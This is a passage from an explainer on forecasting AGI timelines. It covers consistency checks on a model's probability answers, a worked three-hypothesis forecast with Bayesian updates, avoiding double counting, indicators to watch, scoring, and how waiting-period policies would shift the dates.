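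| AGI by the end of 2030, if there is such a researcher by the end of 2028? | 70% | – |

Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but some contradict each other. The chance that AGI has arrived can't fall as the date gets later, and the answers pass this check, rising from 35% to 60% to 90%. However, the rise from 35% to 60% implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives between 2031 and 2035, and the model gave 40%. The model also gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and a 45% chance of no AGI by then, which add up to 105% instead of 100%. Finally, a 60% chance by the end of 2035 means the median can't be later than 2035, but the model gave 2038.

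The conflict over 2030 is less obvious. A 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher, multiplied by a 70% chance of AGI if there is one, gives a 42% chance of both. The total chance of AGI by 2030 must be at least 42%, because AGI might also arrive without such a researcher.

These checks show that the answers conflict, but not which number to change. The user can show the model the conflicts and ask for one corrected set of answers, with reasons for each change. That will make the forecast easier to use, though not necessarily more accurate. A model could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2031 without contradicting itself, and when Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's answers to remove certain contradictions, its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

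The model's answers about how it would update on new evidence should also be consistent with its current forecast. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and a 40% chance that an AI will learn a new office job from a month of ordinary feedback by the end of 2027. If its AGI forecast would rise to 75% if that happened and stay at 60% otherwise, its average future forecast is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 60% = 66%, so its current forecast should already be above 60%. To justify 60% today, the forecast would have to drop to 50% if no AI had learned such a job by the end of 2027.

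## Combining the evidence into a forecast and keeping it current

One manageable method for choosing probabilities without taking them from a chatbot is to list a few ways AI might develop, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate when AGI would arrive in each case.

This example forecasts the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system counts even if it exists only inside a company. Three named researchers who don't work for an AI company decide whether it has arrived. Every number in the example is illustrative, including the later thresholds and costs.

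### Three hypotheses

A forecaster can assign probabilities to three hypotheses: current methods are enough to reach AGI, AGI needs further breakthroughs, or AGI never arrives. The third includes a permanent ban as well as impossibility. The hypotheses don't overlap and together cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Weight | AGI by end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
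|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 45% | 60% | 85% | 97% |
| AGI needs further breakthroughs | 40% | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| AGI never arrives | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Combined forecast** | **100%** | **31%** | **48%** | **68%** |

The combined forecast for a date is the sum of each hypothesis's weight multiplied by its chance of AGI by then. For 2028 that is 0.45 × 60% + 0.40 × 10% + 0.15 × 0% = 31%.

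These numbers are guesses, but other forecasts help show what is reasonable. The 60% is more cautious than the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance a year earlier without assuming that current methods suffice. For the breakthrough hypothesis, 25% and 60% lie between the breakthrough-rate calculation's results for one missing method and for two, if engineering takes another two years. The 15% for "never" is fairly high, since LEAP's experts left 20% for "after 2100 or never".

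The combined median is around mid-2031, but neither of the hypotheses in which AGI arrives has its median in that year. The median is before the end of 2028 if current methods suffice and around 2034 if AGI needs breakthroughs. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) similarly objects to summarising Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 as "4 years". Most people would take that to mean three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of AGI within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

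### Changing the weights or the definition

| Change to the example | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 48% | 68% |
| Weights of 20%, 60% and 20% | 18% | 32% | 55% |
| Weights of 65%, 30% and 5% | 42% | 63% | 81% |
| "Never" cut to 5%, the other two scaled up | 35% | 54% | 76% |
| If current methods suffice, 30% by 2028 instead of 60% | 18% | 48% | 68% |
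| Event: superhuman AI researcher | 46% | 60% | 75% |
| Event: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 8% | 23% | 50% |

The last two rows keep the original weights but use different chances of arrival. For a superhuman AI researcher, the chances are 80%, 94% and 99% if current methods suffice, and 25%, 45% and 75% if breakthroughs are necessary. For HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers, the chances are 15%, 45% and 80% if current methods suffice, and 2%, 8% and 35% if breakthroughs are necessary.

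Changing the definition moves the 2028 figure from 8% to 46%, a wider range than either change of weights produces. Strictly, the weights should change with the definition, since AI might need a breakthrough to do a plumber's job but not to do AI research.

Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that automated researchers would quickly find any missing methods should raise the 10% in the breakthrough row, because those methods would still be breakthroughs. Raising it to 40% lifts the combined forecast for 2028 to 43% with the weights unchanged.

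### Updating on a new measurement

Suppose that in 2027 independent evaluators study a second laboratory and find that AI has sped up its research about as much as METR estimated at Anthropic. To update, the forecaster estimates how likely that finding would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the new weights:

new weight = old weight × chance of the finding / sum of these products for all the hypotheses

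| Hypothesis | Old weight | Chance of the finding | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 45% | 50% | 22.5% | 70% |
| AGI needs further breakthroughs | 40% | 20% | 8% | 25% |
| AGI never arrives | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | – | 32% | 100% |

The forecast rises to about 45% by the end of 2028, 66% by 2030 and 83% by 2035. Only the ratios between the three chances matter, so 25%, 10% and 5% would have given the same result.

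The forecaster should probably also change the dates within each hypothesis, because faster research brings AGI closer if current methods suffice. Raising the 2028 probability under that hypothesis from 60% to 70% would bring the overall 2028 forecast to 52%.

The total of 32% is how likely the forecaster thought it was, beforehand, that the evaluators would find such a speed-up. If they look properly and don't find one, the same rule lowers the 2028 forecast from 31% to 25%. If nobody does the study, the forecast shouldn't change much, since a laboratory might refuse access for many reasons.

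The hard part is choosing the probabilities. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic, but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's study is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about whether an AI that excels at research will soon master everything else. Mastering other fields could depend on collecting data in them. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up.

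A forecaster persuaded by this might put the chance of seeing the finding at 30% if current methods suffice, 25% if AGI needs breakthroughs and 20% if it never arrives. The 2028 forecast would then rise only to 34%. So two people can accept the same measurement and apply the same rule, yet disagree about how much it should change the forecast.

### Counting a measurement only once

METR published its Anthropic study on 5 November 2026. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 6 November, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarised the finding and its limitations, and Cotra published her calculation of how much more productive researchers must have become. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. By 18 November, Mowshowitz had collected enough reactions for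 a long post.

Someone following the news could easily have read five accounts of rapid acceleration within a week, all based on METR's interpretation of data from one company.

Suppose our forecaster treats five such accounts of the second laboratory as separate findings, and applies the 50%, 20% and 10% each time. The weight on current methods rises to 99%, the weight on "never" falls to 0.01%, and the 2028 forecast reaches 60%, even though all five accounts describe the same study.

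To avoid this, the forecaster should ask how likely each new account is under each hypothesis, given what is already known. Once the evaluators had published their finding, a news agency would have reported it whether or not current methods suffice. The chance of such a report is about the same in all three rows, so the weights don't change. A calculation like Cotra's can show that a finding means more than it first seemed to, which is a reason to revise the original chances, but it isn't a second observation. A study by different people at another company, using other methods, would be much closer to one.

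The same problem affects the starting weights. If the 45% takes account of Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts, it already includes METR's study of Anthropic, and updating on that study would count it twice. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to limit double counting by publishing probabilities close to their own view, before adjusting for what others think. Otherwise forecaster A moves towards forecaster B's view, B takes this as confirmation, and both become more confident without any new evidence.

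### Signs to watch

A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the forecast, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that would show how far AI has taken over AI research. These include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips. The paper suggests that outsiders could estimate some of these from public sources, and recommends combining several because each has weaknesses.

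| Sign | Threshold | Review date | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research elsewhere | Independent evaluators find AI has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast at a laboratory other than Anthropic | 30 June 2027 | Earlier |
| Learning on the job | An AI learns a new office job from a month of ordinary feedback | 31 December 2027 | Earlier |
| Research staff | A leading laboratory cuts its research staff by a quarter and its models keep improving as fast | 31 December 2027 | Earlier |
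| Long software tasks | No model completes 80% of tasks that take a person two weeks | 31 December 2027 | Later |
| Reliability | The five best models still average below 90% on *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test of questions that people find easy, when they must be right every time | 31 December 2027 | Later |
| General capability | The Epoch Capabilities Index rises more slowly in 2027 than it did in 2025 | 31 January 2028 | Later |
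| Computing power | The leading laboratory's computing power grows less than 1.5-fold in a year | 31 January 2028 | Later |

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If the recent trend continued from METR's November result, models would reach two-week tasks at a 50% success rate around March 2027. Starting from the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours at 80% success, they would reach two-week tasks at that rate in autumn 2027. Reaching them on time should hardly change a forecast that already assumes the trend will continue. Missing them would be more informative, so the table lists missing them rather than reaching them.

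The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Kwa guessed that the share was already 25–50% in January 2026. There is no agreed way to measure it, so AI may have passed this threshold without anyone being able to prove it.

Even a more precise threshold can be hard to apply. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. After reading METR's study, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said only that it might do so soon.

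For this reason, Sarma and colleagues don't recommend tying an automatic response to each indicator. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and saturated one benchmark after another, but no single result has changed policy much. Indicators also go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues' table listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below experts, months before AI solved nearly all of it.

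### Recording and scoring the forecast

A useful record lists the date, the exact event, the weights, the chances of arrival, any conditions and the evidence already included. When the forecast changes, the forecaster adds a new entry with the reason and leaves the old one unchanged.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is a good example of how to revise a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group listed its reasons, including a new version of METR's time horizon data and results from three new models. The group planned to update every quarter, but other work delayed the second update until August. That update changed the dates only slightly, but by November the group had moved them a great deal. Regular reviews are useful, but forecasters shouldn't wait for the next one to respond to news as important as METR's study.

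The worked forecast can first be scored in January 2029. Its 31% probability will have a Brier score of 0.48 if top-expert-dominating AI has arrived by the end of 2028, and 0.10 if it hasn't. The forecaster can get seven more scores sooner, by early 2028, by giving each sign in the table a probability now.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better to be more precise and to include predictions about what would happen along the way. It sets out a testable version of the prediction and gives it about a 6% chance.

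Forecasts of intermediate steps can reveal a mistake early. In Redwood Research's 2025 update, Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks at a 50% success rate around the start of 2028. The recent doubling time is closer to 110 days, so AI is on course to reach that horizon about ten months sooner. Because he forecast a rate as well as a date, readers could see before 2028 that progress was faster than he expected.

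Forecasters can also use a score to adjust their next forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. They calculated that, at this rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The record should also state how the forecast will change if AGI still hasn't arrived. If 2028 ends without top-expert-dominating AI, the weights in the worked example become 26% for current methods, 52% for breakthroughs and 22% for "never". The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 48% to 25%, and the median moves from 2031 to around 2035. Critics may then accuse the forecaster of pushing the date back to avoid admitting a mistake, but an entry from 2026 would show that this shift was part of the original forecast.

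### Acting on a wide forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several futures instead of arguing about the exact date. They compare this to military planning, in which governments prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind recent crises, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those crises could take.

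Planning only for the most likely case would often fail. Ord divided Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by American presidential term. AGI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period. Ord also warns ministers against picking whichever credible date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't ignore it just because experts also think it could credibly stay quiet.

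#### The costs of preparing too early and too late

If AGI arrives before governments are ready, the damage could be severe, while a government that trains evaluators twenty years too soon has mostly wasted some money. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth doing when the chance of needing it is above C / L. Suppose evaluation teams cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrived by the end of 2028. They are worth funding if the probability of AGI by then is above 10%, so forecasts of 18%, 31% and 45% all support the same decision.

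Suppose instead that strict limits on AI development cost $4 billion and would prevent the same harm. The threshold is then 40%, so the limits aren't worth it at 31% but are at 45%. The hypothetical study of a second laboratory would change this decision but not the first one.

The rule is easy to abuse, because almost any precaution seems justified if the possible catastrophe is large enough. Sarma and colleagues note that the harms of bad regulation are real but hard to measure. Bad regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research that nobody will know was missing. Leaving out these harms makes C too small.

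They therefore favour measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums. The timing of other measures depends on the problem. Security rules should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, before it goes on sale, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but governments need years to build the systems that deliver it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of these preparations won't be ready in time.

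A wide forecast also makes some slow projects worthwhile. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Under the worked forecast, it would keep a little under half. Even then, a slow project that would otherwise be three times as valuable as a quick one is the better choice. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early AGI, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that would help only if it comes late.

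#### Forecasts that depend on policy

A government can't tell from a forecast of a 31% chance of AGI by 2028 whether a particular law would change that number. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies.

At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Within days, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects.

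| Policy | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland also estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

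In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results are close to Lifland's, but they used the same group's forecasting model, so the agreement adds little evidence that the forecasting model is right.

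If the worked forecast assumes no waiting period, and the chance of arrival rises evenly until the end of 2028, a four-month delay lowers the 31% to about 26%. A government can weigh that five-point reduction against the policy's cost.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the 45%, the 60% or the 10%, so the 31% forecast looks more precise than it is. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. If "never" stays at 15%, but the weight on current methods varies from 25% to 65% and the chance of AGI by 2028 if they suffice varies from 30% to 75%, the forecast for 2028 ranges from 14% to 51%. "Roughly 30%, but 15% or 50% would also be defensible" is a more honest summary than 31%.

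Someone who refuses to write down probabilities still has to decide whether to hire evaluators or start a five-year project, and that decision implies a view about the odds. Writing the probabilities down lets other people find the part they disagree with.

Suppose two forecasters both give an 18% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The first uses the original weights but thinks there is only a 30% chance of AGI by then even if current methods suffice. The second uses weights of 20%, 60% and 20%, and mostly expects AGI to need breakthroughs. Their forecasts for 2035 differ, at 68% and 55% respectively. If they both accept the study of the second laboratory and give it the same chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the first moves to 24% for 2028 and the second to 30%.
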